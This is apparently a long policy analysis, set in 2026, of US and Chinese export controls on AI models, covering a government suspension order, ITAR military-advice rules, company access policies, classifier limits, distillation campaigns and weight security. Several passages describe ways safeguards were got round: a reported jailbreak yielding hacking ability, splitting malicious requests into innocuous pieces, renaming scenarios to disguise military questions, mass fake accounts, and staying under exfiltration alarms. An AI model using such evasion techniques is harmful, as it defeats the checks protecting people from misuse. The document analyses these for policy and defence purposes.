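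Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5.21 pm and contained no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut down both models worldwide but kept its other models available.

Checking who logs in would not have been enough to comply with the rule, because many companies' own software sends requests to a model automatically. An American firm could have broken the rule if its one Canadian programmer used an internal tool that passed questions to Fable 5, even if the programmer didn't know the tool used the model.

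Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote again on 26 June, exempting "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the approved organisations were American ones that run and defend critical infrastructure. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore became available again to a small group before the public version did. On 30 June the department withdrew the whole order, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

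Also on 26 June, another AI developer announced that it would release its newest models first to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. The government issued no public order. After what happened to Anthropic, a company might well agree to such a request without waiting for a letter, so the government may not need a firm legal basis to influence who gets a new model.

### The reason was hacking

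According to press reports, the letter came about because an American company had warned senior officials about Fable 5. Researchers had reportedly found a way round its safeguards that would let a user find unknown flaws in software and write working attacks on them. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the government published no evidence of its own. Neither side suggested that the model's advice on strategy was the danger.

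No government is publicly known to have restricted a particular model because of the military or strategic advice it could give. The AI Diffusion Rule covered models based on the amount of computation used to train them, regardless of what they were good at. When China's commerce ministry proposed controls on models in October 2026, it cited attacks on infrastructure and government systems. The United States has justified its chip controls partly by pointing to AI's use in military planning, but those controls apply to hardware.

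Officials could more easily write a rule about hacking than one about strategic advice, because hacking is easier to test. A tester can give a model a program with a known flaw and see within hours whether it breaks in. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could eventually publish technical thresholds for the models that concern it, so that developers would know whether their models were covered. For hacking, such a threshold might be a score on a set of test attacks. Nobody has an equally good test for strategic advice. A rule aimed at models that give good strategic advice would probably have to rely on general measures such as training compute, and would also cover many models that were good only at other things, such as chemistry or accounting.

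### Two legal grounds

Lutnick relied partly on section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR. The section lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and a frontier model plausibly fits that description. But it also requires the government to identify such technologies through a process that includes public comment, and Anthropic's letter came without that process. The department could answer that interim controls exist for cases too urgent to wait.

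The other ground was section 744.22 of the EAR. It lets BIS send an is-informed letter if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence organisation in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking skills gave BIS a factual basis for seeing such a risk. But the firm considers it unprecedented to use this ground to require a licence for every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

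BIS could reply that a ban limited to China would achieve little if Chinese intelligence officers can open an account through a front company in Canada. That is a reasonable argument for checking foreign customers carefully, but a much weaker one for cutting off Anthropic's own foreign engineers, whom the company already knew.

Section 744.22 would also be an awkward basis for restricting military advice. It covers the intelligence and reconnaissance organisations of a country's armed services. In the island example, the officers who estimate where enemy patrols are might belong to such an organisation, but the officers who choose between the convoy and the night runs probably wouldn't. Another BIS section covers military users in general, but Mayer Brown doesn't list it among the letter's grounds.

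Both grounds also depend on whether a model is something the EAR control. To count as "technology", a model would have to be information required to develop, produce or use some item, and Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick's letter never identified such an item. The 2025 rule avoided this problem by listing weights themselves as a controlled item, but by June 2026 the government was ignoring that rule.

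One provision of the EAR, section 744.6, applies even when no item is exported. It restricts "support" by Americans and American companies, including any service they know may help a Chinese military-intelligence organisation. If a US company knowingly let such an organisation question its chatbot about an enemy's likely plans, it would probably need a licence even though no weights or software had left the country. But the provision requires knowledge, so a company deceived about its customer would have a good defence.

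### Is using a model an export?

For years BIS told cloud companies that letting customers use software over the internet was not an export. In January 2009 it told a company that a provider renting out computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (BIS 2009, quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). A 2011 opinion said cloud companies did not need licences for foreign IT staff who could see customers' controlled data. BIS (2014) again found no export when customers of an online store ran programs without downloading them. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) credits the 2014 opinion with letting the online software industry grow quickly.

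Fable 5's customers had only hosted access, much like the store's customers, so under the 2014 reasoning Anthropic had not exported anything.

But the analogy has a weakness, because a language model, unlike an accounting program, can write new code for its user. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the law firm Wiley Rein explains that BIS's position held only if the foreign user received no code and no controlled technology (Wiley Rein, 2026). If Fable 5 wrote a working attack program for a user in Shanghai, BIS could argue that Anthropic had exported that program. Mayer Brown mentions a narrow reading of the letter along these lines, in which BIS was concerned with what the model could produce and wasn't claiming power over AI models in general.

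A narrow reading of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) would exclude most military advice. "Send the convoy, because they will move their patrols after the second night" isn't code, and nobody needs it to build or operate a controlled item. Instructions for repairing a missile's guidance system might be covered. The EAR therefore fit a model's technical answers much better than its judgements about what an enemy will do.

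The opinions don't bind BIS permanently, because an agency can change its interpretation if it explains why. Latham & Watkins note that the opinions answered specific questions about cloud providers and were never meant as a complete set of rules. BIS partly changed its position in November 2026 with its rule on rented compute, but it kept the older position for most online software.

### The bill and the lawsuit

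Since 2024 Congress has considered settling the matter through the Remote Access Security Act, the bill that Glueck opposes. The House passed one version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed another in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. According to Latham & Watkins, the bill would let BIS write rules but does not specify what those rules should be. Its sponsors mainly want to control rented chips, but the wording is broad enough to cover other items, perhaps including a hosted model.

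The bill's supporters say BIS lacks this power now, which is awkward for the government. Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate version, said BIS "has no authority to require a license" for people who train models on remote American chips. Mayer Brown takes the bill's existence as a sign that Lutnick's letter went beyond the law. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since Congress sometimes passes laws to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

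The Senate version of the bill lists examples of what it is meant to prevent, including training models that help make weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or conduct surveillance that undermines human rights. Military planning isn't among them, though BIS could probably still cover it under the bill's general wording.

In mid-November, ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reported that the bill still hadn't cleared the Senate. If the Senate hasn't passed it when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill lapses and its sponsors must start again.

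Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product around Fable 5. On 23 June it sued in Washington, asking a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It argued, among other things, that the government had gone beyond the export-control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Such cases are hard to win because the statute exempts export controls from most of the law that lets people challenge federal agencies. A company generally has to show that the government had no power to issue the order, not just that the order was hasty or badly explained.

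The government withdrew the order a week after Legion sued. Courts normally drop a case once there is no order left to cancel, unless the government seems likely to do the same thing again. Legion could argue that it is, since BIS can write another letter in a day. It is unclear whether the suit survived the withdrawal and how the question it raised should be answered. If a future administration cites the June letter as a precedent for cutting off a model, the affected company can raise the same objections, which remain unanswered.

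### Military advice as a defence service

The State Department runs a separate set of controls, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). They cover weapons and also "defence services", which Americans may not provide to foreigners without a licence. Because of the US arms embargo, the department's policy is to refuse licences for China.

Section 120.32 of the ITAR, as reorganised in 2022, defines these services. They include helping foreigners to make or use weapons, giving them controlled technical data, and providing military training to "foreign units and forces". Under the definition, such training can include "military advice".

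That wording fits a military adviser better than anything in the EAR. The list also includes correspondence courses and "media of all kinds", so an American can't avoid the rule by teaching remotely. The ITAR also require approval for a defence service even if everything the adviser relies on is in the public domain. Two of the strongest arguments against applying the EAR to a chatbot therefore fail under the ITAR.

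A lawyer could still argue that advice counts only when it teaches a force to do something, because the definition lists "military advice" as a form of training. Under that reading, showing PLA officers how to compare courses of action would need a licence, but recommending a convoy on one occasion might not. In July 2024 the State Department proposed moving military assistance out of this definition and into a separate entry on the list of controlled arms. If it adopts the proposal, the new wording will replace the text discussed here and could remove the ambiguity.

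The legal question would be whether the model's provider had supplied the service, since a model can't break the law. Suppose an American company signed a contract with a PLA headquarters, connected its model to the headquarters' charts and ship records, and adjusted it until the staff were satisfied with its plans. Few lawyers would advise the company to do that without a licence. The company would be helping a particular foreign force to plan, and it would probably make little difference that software wrote the plans.

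Export law is harder to apply when the user has an ordinary account. If a PLA officer posing as a shipping consultant asks how to supply an island under threat, the answer may be excellent military advice to a foreign force. But the provider offers the same service to everyone and doesn't know whom it is helping. In that respect it resembles a publisher that sells a copy of a book on naval strategy in Beijing. The State Department can't sensibly treat every such book as a defence service, and a publisher would have a strong free-speech defence if the department tried.

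Publishing a model's weights is even further from giving advice, because the developer releases the same file to everyone and never sees the questions users ask. The Chinese researchers who turned Meta's Llama into ChatBIT did the military part of the work themselves.

### The comparison with the pilots

Prosecutors have used these rules against people accused of selling military skill to China without shipping any weapons. The best-known example is Daniel Duggan, a former US Marine Corps pilot who became an Australian citizen. Australian police arrested him in October 2022 at the request of the United States. US prosecutors allege in the indictment that he trained Chinese military pilots at a flying school in South Africa between 2010 and 2012, including in how to land on an aircraft carrier. Duggan denies the charges. Australia's government approved his extradition in December 2024, and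 he challenged the decision in court.

The case shows that the government treats skill as something a person can export. A pilot who teaches carrier landings gives a navy an ability that might otherwise take years and many accidents to learn. An AI adviser that taught a military staff to plan better would also transfer a skill, and it could teach hundreds of staffs at once.

The main difference between Duggan's case and an AI company's is what the provider knew. To convict someone under the arms-export statute, which allows up to 20 years in prison, prosecutors must prove that the person broke the law wilfully. They allege that the State Department told Duggan by email in 2008 that he needed permission to train a foreign air force. An instructor who meets his students every day can hardly claim not to know who they are, though he might dispute that they were military, whereas a company with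 millions of accounts often does not know who its users are.

The company could learn from American intelligence, or from its own monitoring, that an account belonged to a PLA planning staff. If it then kept the account open to earn the fees, the facts would start to look like those alleged against Duggan. The State Department can also impose civil penalties without proving intent, which gives companies a reason to look for such accounts. But too heavy a penalty might discourage them from looking, because a company that never investigates its users is less likely to learn the facts that would make it criminally liable.

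The State Department isn't publicly known to have applied the defence-service rule to a chatbot's answer. The rule would most plausibly apply to work that an American company knowingly did for the PLA, but no leading American AI company is openly seeking such work. The rule does much less to stop Chinese officers from using a general model under false names.

### China's mirror image

China is drawing up export controls on its own models. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries issued Announcement 48, which proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of restricted exports. Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest cover solar power and biomedicine, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). A company would need a licence to export a covered model's weights, source code or training methods.

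ChinaTalk (2026) describes three thresholds, any one of which would bring a model under the rule:

- Its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same figure as in the abandoned American rule.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as overall performance, specialised ability, usage or safety.

The Straits Times reports a narrower version of the rule, in which the model must also have been trained on "important data", a Chinese legal term for information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or the public. If that condition applies to every model, a developer could argue that the rule doesn't cover its system, regardless of size.

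No Chinese model currently reaches the threshold for training compute. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a fifth of the limit. Four models already meet the size threshold, because Chinese developers short of computing power build large models that use only a small share of their parameters at a time. The name of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B suggests that it has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses 95 billion of them for each word fragment. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each fragment, so if Alibaba trained the model on 40 trillion fragments, the total would be about 2.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The American measure would not have covered this model, which the Chinese measure classes among the most important in the country.

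The third threshold gives officials the most discretion, because the draft doesn't name a ranking body and rankings often disagree. A small model might qualify by coming tenth in the world on one specialised test. In principle, that test could be one of military planning, so the Chinese draft could cover a model that is good at military advice more directly than any American rule has, though nothing suggests that this was the intent.

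China's commerce ministry said the controls wouldn't apply when foreigners use a restricted model through an app, website or other online service. Installing the model on computers abroad would count as an export, but the ministry might license this automatically if the Chinese provider owned the computers. Lutnick's letter, by contrast, cut off foreigners who could only ask Fable 5 questions and would never have held its weights.

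The rules differ because the two governments had different concerns. The US government feared what foreigners might do with the model's answers. ChinaTalk interprets the Chinese controls on frontier models as mainly protecting intellectual property, and a customer who sees only answers learns much less about how to build the model. Under the draft, a foreign army could therefore still ask a Chinese model for military advice, although a Chinese company would be able to read its questions.

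The effect on open weights is uncertain. The ministry says that technology already in the public domain is exempt and that it will simplify procedures for open-source exports, for example through automatic licences. But publishing the weights of a new model above the thresholds would apparently require some form of approval. Officials could therefore delay a release, and foreign users of the best open models would depend on their consent.

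Part of the announcement took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register certain exports of the listed technologies in advance, including sales of intellectual property, licences to foreign users and deals that put a Chinese owner of the technology under foreign control. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the list that required registration while still a draft. It links the rule on foreign control to Manus, a Chinese AI company that moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta before Beijing had the deal reversed.

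Comments on the draft closed on 15 November, after which the ministries could adopt, change or abandon it. The duty to register lasts until a revised list takes effect. Weights that are already public will stay exempt, so Chinese developers have good reason to publish their largest models before the revised list takes effect. Any models they publish will remain available to every army.

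## Company rules on access, and their gaps

American export law leaves most decisions about who may use a hosted model to the company that runs it. Developers look at who users are, where they are, who owns their employers, and what they want the model to do.

Suppose a shipping firm in Singapore opens an account with an American developer. Its network address places it in a country the developer serves, but company records may show that a firm in Shenzhen owns 60 per cent of it. A passport check shows who opened the account, and the firm's questions may reveal whether it is planning cargo deliveries or a blockade. A determined user can get round any of these checks by routing traffic through another country, hiding the owner behind a shell company, using someone else's identity or asking questions that don't mention a blockade.

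### Place and ownership

OpenAI decides who can use its models mainly by where they are. In June 2024 it warned users in China that from 9 July it would take further steps to stop their software from reaching its models. Daily Sabah reported that Baidu and Alibaba responded by offering those users free credit and help moving to Chinese models.

A rule based on location doesn't cover a Chinese company's branches abroad. Anthropic closed that gap in its terms in September 2025. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any organisation that is controlled, through its ownership, from a place where Anthropic doesn't offer its products, wherever the organisation operates. This includes any business more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in such places. The Decoder reported that the rule also applies to Russia, Iran and North Korea.

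If a Beijing company owns 60 per cent of a holding company in Dubai, which owns all of an engineering firm in Germany, the German firm loses access. A firm that is 40 per cent Chinese-owned falls below the ownership threshold, though the wording about control might still cover it if the Chinese shareholder chose its directors. The test applies to companies' ownership, not their employees' citizenship, so a Chinese citizen working for an American firm may use Claude. The government's June 2026 order on two of Anthropic's models would have forbidden this without a licence.

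Anthropic says it made the rule because Chinese law can force a company to share data or help the intelligence services, even if its staff object. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule was meant to limit military and intelligence use and would cost the company "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue (Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025)).

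### The Singapore subsidiaries

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google were supplying AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, and both suppliers confirmed it. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of firms it accuses of links to China's military. Il Sole 24 Ore notes that the sales were still legal. The list mainly limits what the Pentagon may buy, and Singapore isn't a restricted destination. Alibaba has asked an American court to take it off the list.

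OpenAI defended the sales, telling the newspaper that access shouldn't depend on nationality alone and that the company serves some Chinese-owned businesses in places where it can enforce its safeguards and watch for misuse, according to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*. Google said its policies forbid distillation, but conceded that geographical limits do little to stop a determined user.

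OpenAI's argument has some merit, because a supplier can monitor a customer more easily when it signs up under its own name than when it hides behind false accounts. In June OpenAI had suspended access for users linked to Alibaba after detecting suspected distillation, and reported them to the US government. But it told the Financial Times about the suspension only after the newspaper contacted it, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*. Monitoring also shows a supplier only the questions and answers, not what the customer does with them.

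The report reopened a debate in Washington about whether the US should restrict AI models as it does chips. Anthropic tightened its checks the same month. OpenAI and Google were still defending rules that based access on location, so a Chinese group that Anthropic turned away could lawfully buy from them.

Anthropic's stricter rule did not keep Alibaba from using Claude either. Anthropic told Congress it believed Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for more than 28.8 million interactions. An ownership rule stops companies that are willing to obey it. For the others, it makes access less reliable because Anthropic keeps closing their accounts, but the interruption can be short. In May 2026 Anthropic shut down a reselling network that served researchers at civilian and military institutions, and the operator was back within days.

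### Rules about purpose

A company's usage policy lists what customers may not do with its models. Anthropic's policy forbids designing or developing weapons, and the company applies this to targeting software as well. OpenAI dropped a general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024 but kept a ban on developing weapons. Such rules plainly cover writing a missile's guidance code, but they might not cover asking whether to send a convoy or ten small boats, because that doesn't involve developing a weapon.

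These companies don't object to military planning as such. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies that refuse fewer requests involving classified material. The planners at US Forces Japan who used Claude to define their command's missions were doing the kind of work a PLA staff might want help with. The difference is who the customer is, so for military advice a developer relies more on its rules about a customer's location, ownership and identity than on its rules about purpose.

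### Why strategic advice is hard to filter

Developers enforce some rules with classifiers, which are programs that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Classifiers work best when the dangerous material is narrow and few people have a good reason to ask for it, as with instructions for making a nerve agent, which are dangerous whoever reads them. They work less well on strategic advice, because its danger depends on who receives it. "Change your route after the second night" is harmless advice for a historian, a delivery company or someone playing a board game, and is dangerous only when given to a naval commander.

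The more innocent conversations a classifier has to screen, the more false alarms it produces. Suppose a million conversations a day involve strategy of some kind, and 100 of them come from a hostile military staff. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of the hostile conversations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest would flag 90 hostile conversations and about 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. If only 10,000 conversations a day concerned nerve agents and 100 were hostile, the same classifier would flag 90 hostile conversations and 99 innocent ones. Human reviewers could check those 189 conversations, but they could hardly check 10,000 a day about strategy, since they would have to ask each customer whether the fleet in question was real.

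A user can also disguise a strategic question by changing the names, so that the island becomes a mining camp and the neighbour's patrols become bandits. The answer is probably almost as useful, because the distances, loads and probabilities stay the same, and Claude planned well in the *WARBENCH* scenarios without any real names or places. A chemist would find this harder, because a request about a particular molecule has to identify the molecule somehow.

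Users can disguise a military request only up to a point, because a full operational plan needs coordinates, ship types and details of enemy weapons, which can reveal who is asking. A careful military staff could ask about an invented case and substitute the real figures on its own computers, but it would then have to do more of the work itself.

The best evidence on how filters perform comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers accounts the company had closed since December 2025. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building hacking tools, but did less well when he split the work into small, harmless-looking pieces. A Russian procurement manager's requests for price quotes and supplier lists were hard to catch because each one was mundane, as most requests in military staff work are.

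Even in biology, where Anthropic has invested heavily in classifiers, it found that the classifiers can't reliably tell a medical researcher from a weapons researcher once the science becomes technical enough. It concluded that it could safely offer the most advanced biological abilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked. A similar programme for strategy would be far harder to design, because biologists who work on dangerous viruses belong to a fairly small number of laboratories, whereas anyone might reasonably ask for help with a negotiation or a war game.

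Identity checks seem to work when they control access to a whole model. Anthropic hasn't seen anyone try to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only approved customers can use. Keeping strategic advice from the PLA in the same way would mean withholding the general-purpose model from the public.

### Military users found so far

Few cases of Chinese military users on hosted American models are public. The clearest is also in Anthropic's September report. A user in China used Claude to build about 16 software modules for electronic warfare and suppressing air defences. Anthropic linked the user to research institutions including the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences. The software ranked radars, missile sites and command posts by value and vulnerability, then assigned jamming aircraft to them over campaigns lasting several days.

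Partway through, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, an early-warning radar and Patriot missile batteries. This is close to military advice, because software that ranks which radar to suppress first produces part of a plan. But Claude mainly wrote the program that does the ranking. Closing the account presumably didn't erase the 12 versions the user had already made, and the software could probably keep working without Claude because the user had connected it to a model on an internal network.

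Anthropic connected the users of two other accounts in China with defence work. One used Claude to draft a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system, apparently for the Chinese navy. After each draft, the user had Claude play a hostile reviewer and then used its criticisms to improve the next draft. The other user ran a three-person team that wrote briefings on foreign microwave weapons for senior officials. Outside China, a user linked to Iran had Claude use public data to compile handbooks that recommended American naval targets.

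In another case, the user apparently didn't know that an American model was involved. Anthropic says that Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and returned the answers as Kimi's. One customer, probably affiliated with the PLA, uploaded surveillance footage of a single person and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. Some of the footage came from cameras outside PLA facilities in Chengdu. If this account is right, Moonshot sent a Chinese military user's sensitive material to an American company.

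OpenAI's public cases mostly involve surveillance and propaganda. IT Brew (2025) reports that OpenAI found people linked to Chinese government bodies trying to use ChatGPT for large-scale social media monitoring. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator.

None of these cases shows a PLA staff asking an American-hosted model to choose between courses of action in a real operation. PLA staffs may not do this, perhaps because it would reveal their plans, or those that do may hide it well. Anthropic chose its examples because they were unusual, and a company can only report the users it catches, so the published cases can't be used to estimate the total number.

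### Distillation in numbers

A military staff doesn't need access to Claude if a Chinese company has already copied part of Claude's ability into its own model. In February 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and its answer. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026) attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, therefore accounted for less than 1 per cent.

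The September report named seven companies and gave much larger figures. It counted exchanges for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
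| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February total. But not every exchange is used to train another model. According to Anthropic, Zhipu used most of its traffic over one ten-day period to clean up material it had already collected, and Moonshot's traffic included requests it had passed on from customers. The counts also cover different periods, so the table ranks the companies only roughly.

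Anthropic used technical traces to attribute the traffic to particular companies. In February, for instance, it matched details of some requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with MiniMax's published product plans (Anthropic). This is reasonable evidence, but outsiders can't check it without Anthropic's records, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation.

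*OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI made similar claims about DeepSeek in February and accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation on 30 September. VOA describes the Moonshot claim more narrowly, saying that OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with the company. Just Security notes that Google also reported attempts to extract Gemini's abilities. Similar complaints from three competitors are better evidence than a complaint from one, though all three would gain from stricter enforcement.

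The accused companies have said little in public. Moonshot told Chinese media that its Kimi K3 model improved because of design changes, not distillation. That could be true even if Moonshot had collected millions of Claude's answers, since it only explains one model's improvement. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reported that DeepSeek hadn't commented publicly on OpenAI's allegations by late February.

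### Washington's response

In April, the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets. Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as American companies get better at detecting distillation (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). This is plausible for a company that needs fresh answers for every new model, but a finished model keeps what it has already learned even if the distillation is detected later.

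In July the administration accused Moonshot of copying Claude Fable. Anthropic's September report describes Moonshot's traffic as going mostly to Opus, another Anthropic model, and describes Zhipu as the company trying to copy Fable's hacking skills.

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. The agencies wrote that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop. They also said the Chinese government "likely" knew of the activity (Associated Press (2026)).

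"The core" is probably too strong, because distillation mostly helps late in training, when developers refine how a model performs particular tasks. Pretraining, the earlier part, builds the model's basic abilities and needs enormous computing power. Chan told VOA that measures against distillation would hurt some Chinese companies sooner, by slowing updates to existing models, while losing rented chips would do more harm to their next flagship models.

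China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. According to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, it described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including Americans, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies on this pretext. The ministry is right about the technique, and American developers routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions. But its reply doesn't address the complaint about fraudulent accounts.

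Companies have also strengthened their own defences. Claude now shows users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full reasoning, which makes its answers less useful for training other models, and Anthropic can demand proof of identity from suspicious accounts. But safeguards on one company's model can lead users to switch to less protected ones. According to Anthropic, Zhipu stopped using Fable because the model's safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because their protection was weaker. When several American companies' models share an ability, protecting it therefore depends heavily on the least careful company.

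### Can distillation pass on strategic skill?

The campaigns Anthropic describes targeted coding, data analysis, the use of software tools, and logical reasoning. Anthropic doesn't list military planning among the targets, but it argues that reasoning carries over to other subjects. In its own research, a model distilled from a stronger one became more capable in dangerous areas such as biology and hacking, even when the exchanges had little to do with those subjects. If that holds for strategy, a company that copied Claude's reasoning to write better software would also get a better military adviser. But the September report gives no details of the experiments, and strategy, unlike biology and hacking, doesn't have answers that someone can check.

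A company copying a stronger model can discard that model's mistakes if it can check the answers. If the stronger model writes 1,000 programs and 700 of them work, a Chinese company can run them all and train only on the 700. Recommendations on whether to threaten a neighbour are harder to sort, so a new model trained on 1,000 of them would learn from the bad ones as well as the good. At best it might become about as good as the stronger model, and it would also copy that model's faults, such as a tendency to treat false reports as true.

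Operational planning is somewhere between the two. A simulation can reject an airdrop that needs more aircraft than the air force has, or a convoy that arrives at low tide. A company could therefore filter thousands of supply plans roughly as it filters programs, though the enemy's behavior in the simulation would still be a guess.

A company could probably collect enough examples. At the rate Anthropic reports for DeepSeek in July, it could collect 100,000 exchanges, as many as ChatBIT's military records, in under three hours. It would be harder to find officers who know what military questions to ask and someone who can judge the answers.

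Researchers could test this by training one copy of an open-weight model on a stronger model's programming answers and another copy on the same number of the stronger model's staff plans, then giving both copies military problems that neither had seen. If the first copy improved almost as much as the second, any large distillation campaign would be a military concern, whatever its subject. If only the second improved, companies could concentrate on accounts that ask for plans. No one has published such a test, but distillation seems likely to pass on a good part of a model's planning ability. How much of the model's judgement in a crisis it passes on is unknown.

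### Stolen weights

If China stole a model's weights, it would have the whole model. The company could not cut off its use by closing an account, and China would not need to collect the model's answers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the research organisation RAND, proposes five levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable attacker. The first level stops amateurs, and the second stops professionals looking for easy targets. The third should withstand criminal gangs and dishonest employees, the fourth the ordinary operations of leading state hackers, and the fifth those states' highest-priority operations. Protecting an American model from a Chinese intelligence service that badly wanted it would require the fourth or fifth level.

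In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protection for its most capable models, requiring two people to approve access to the weights and limiting how fast data could leave its systems. Because weights are large, the speed limit gives the company much longer to notice a theft. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. A thief could copy that in about 33 minutes at a gigabyte a second, but would need more than 23 days if they had to stay below a megabyte a second to avoid an alarm.

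But Anthropic did not require those measures to stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company. At least on paper, then, its 2025 standard was not enough to keep a model from the PLA.

Insiders are also a risk. In 2024 the Justice Department charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Such secrets can help a rival build its own system even without the model's weights.

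### Published weights

A developer can't enforce its access rules once it publishes a model's weights. OpenAI blocks Chinese IP addresses from ChatGPT, but in August 2025 it released gpt-oss, two open-weight models that anyone may download under a licence with no ban on military use. The larger one can run on a single advanced chip. If a PLA laboratory ran its own copy, OpenAI couldn't update the model, change its filters or cut off access, as it can with its hosted models.

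A developer can still decide what to publish, and keeping its best models closed preserves its lead over anyone who relies on free models. The Trump administration wants American companies to publish more. In July 2026, it backed open-weight models the same week it accused Moonshot of copying Fable, and Kratsios wrote that legitimate distillation plays "a vital role" in open innovation (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026)).

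Distillation and open release can also be combined. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's answers to train three generations of its Qwen models, from 3.5 to 3.7. Alibaba publishes the weights of many Qwen models, and in January 2026 the PLA sought servers that could run Qwen. If Anthropic is right, a Chinese military headquarters could get part of Claude's ability by downloading a free model, without an account with an American company.

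## Controls on chips and rented computing power

A PLA headquarters that downloads Qwen still needs chips to run it, and Alibaba needed many more to train it. The US government can't recall a model that anyone may copy, so it has put most of its effort into controlling the hardware.

### Why chips are easier to control than models

Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them in minutes, but making an advanced chip takes a factory that costs billions of dollars. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the vast majority of Nvidia's. Because these chips depend on American technology, US export rules apply even when they are shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia without entering the United States.

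AI models need chips for both training and running. Running one copy takes far fewer chips than training does, but the total grows with the number of users and the time the model spends on each problem. A shortage of chips can therefore leave a country with weaker models, or with good models that few people can use. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported in 2025 that the shortage had hurt Chinese companies most when they tried to serve customers. Moonshot's Kimi K2 did very well in tests, but it ran so slowly that it drew complaints, which the company publicly acknowledged within days.

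Chinese chipmakers can't quickly fill the gap. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, assumes very generously that Huawei makes two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, Huawei would produce only about 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and, because Nvidia's output is growing faster, about 2 per cent in 2027. According to Feith's Hudson Institute testimony, leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have called limited access to advanced chips the main constraint on their ambitions.

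### From the 2022 rule to the H200

In October 2022 BIS restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, partly because it feared that more computing power would make China's military planning and decisions faster and more accurate.

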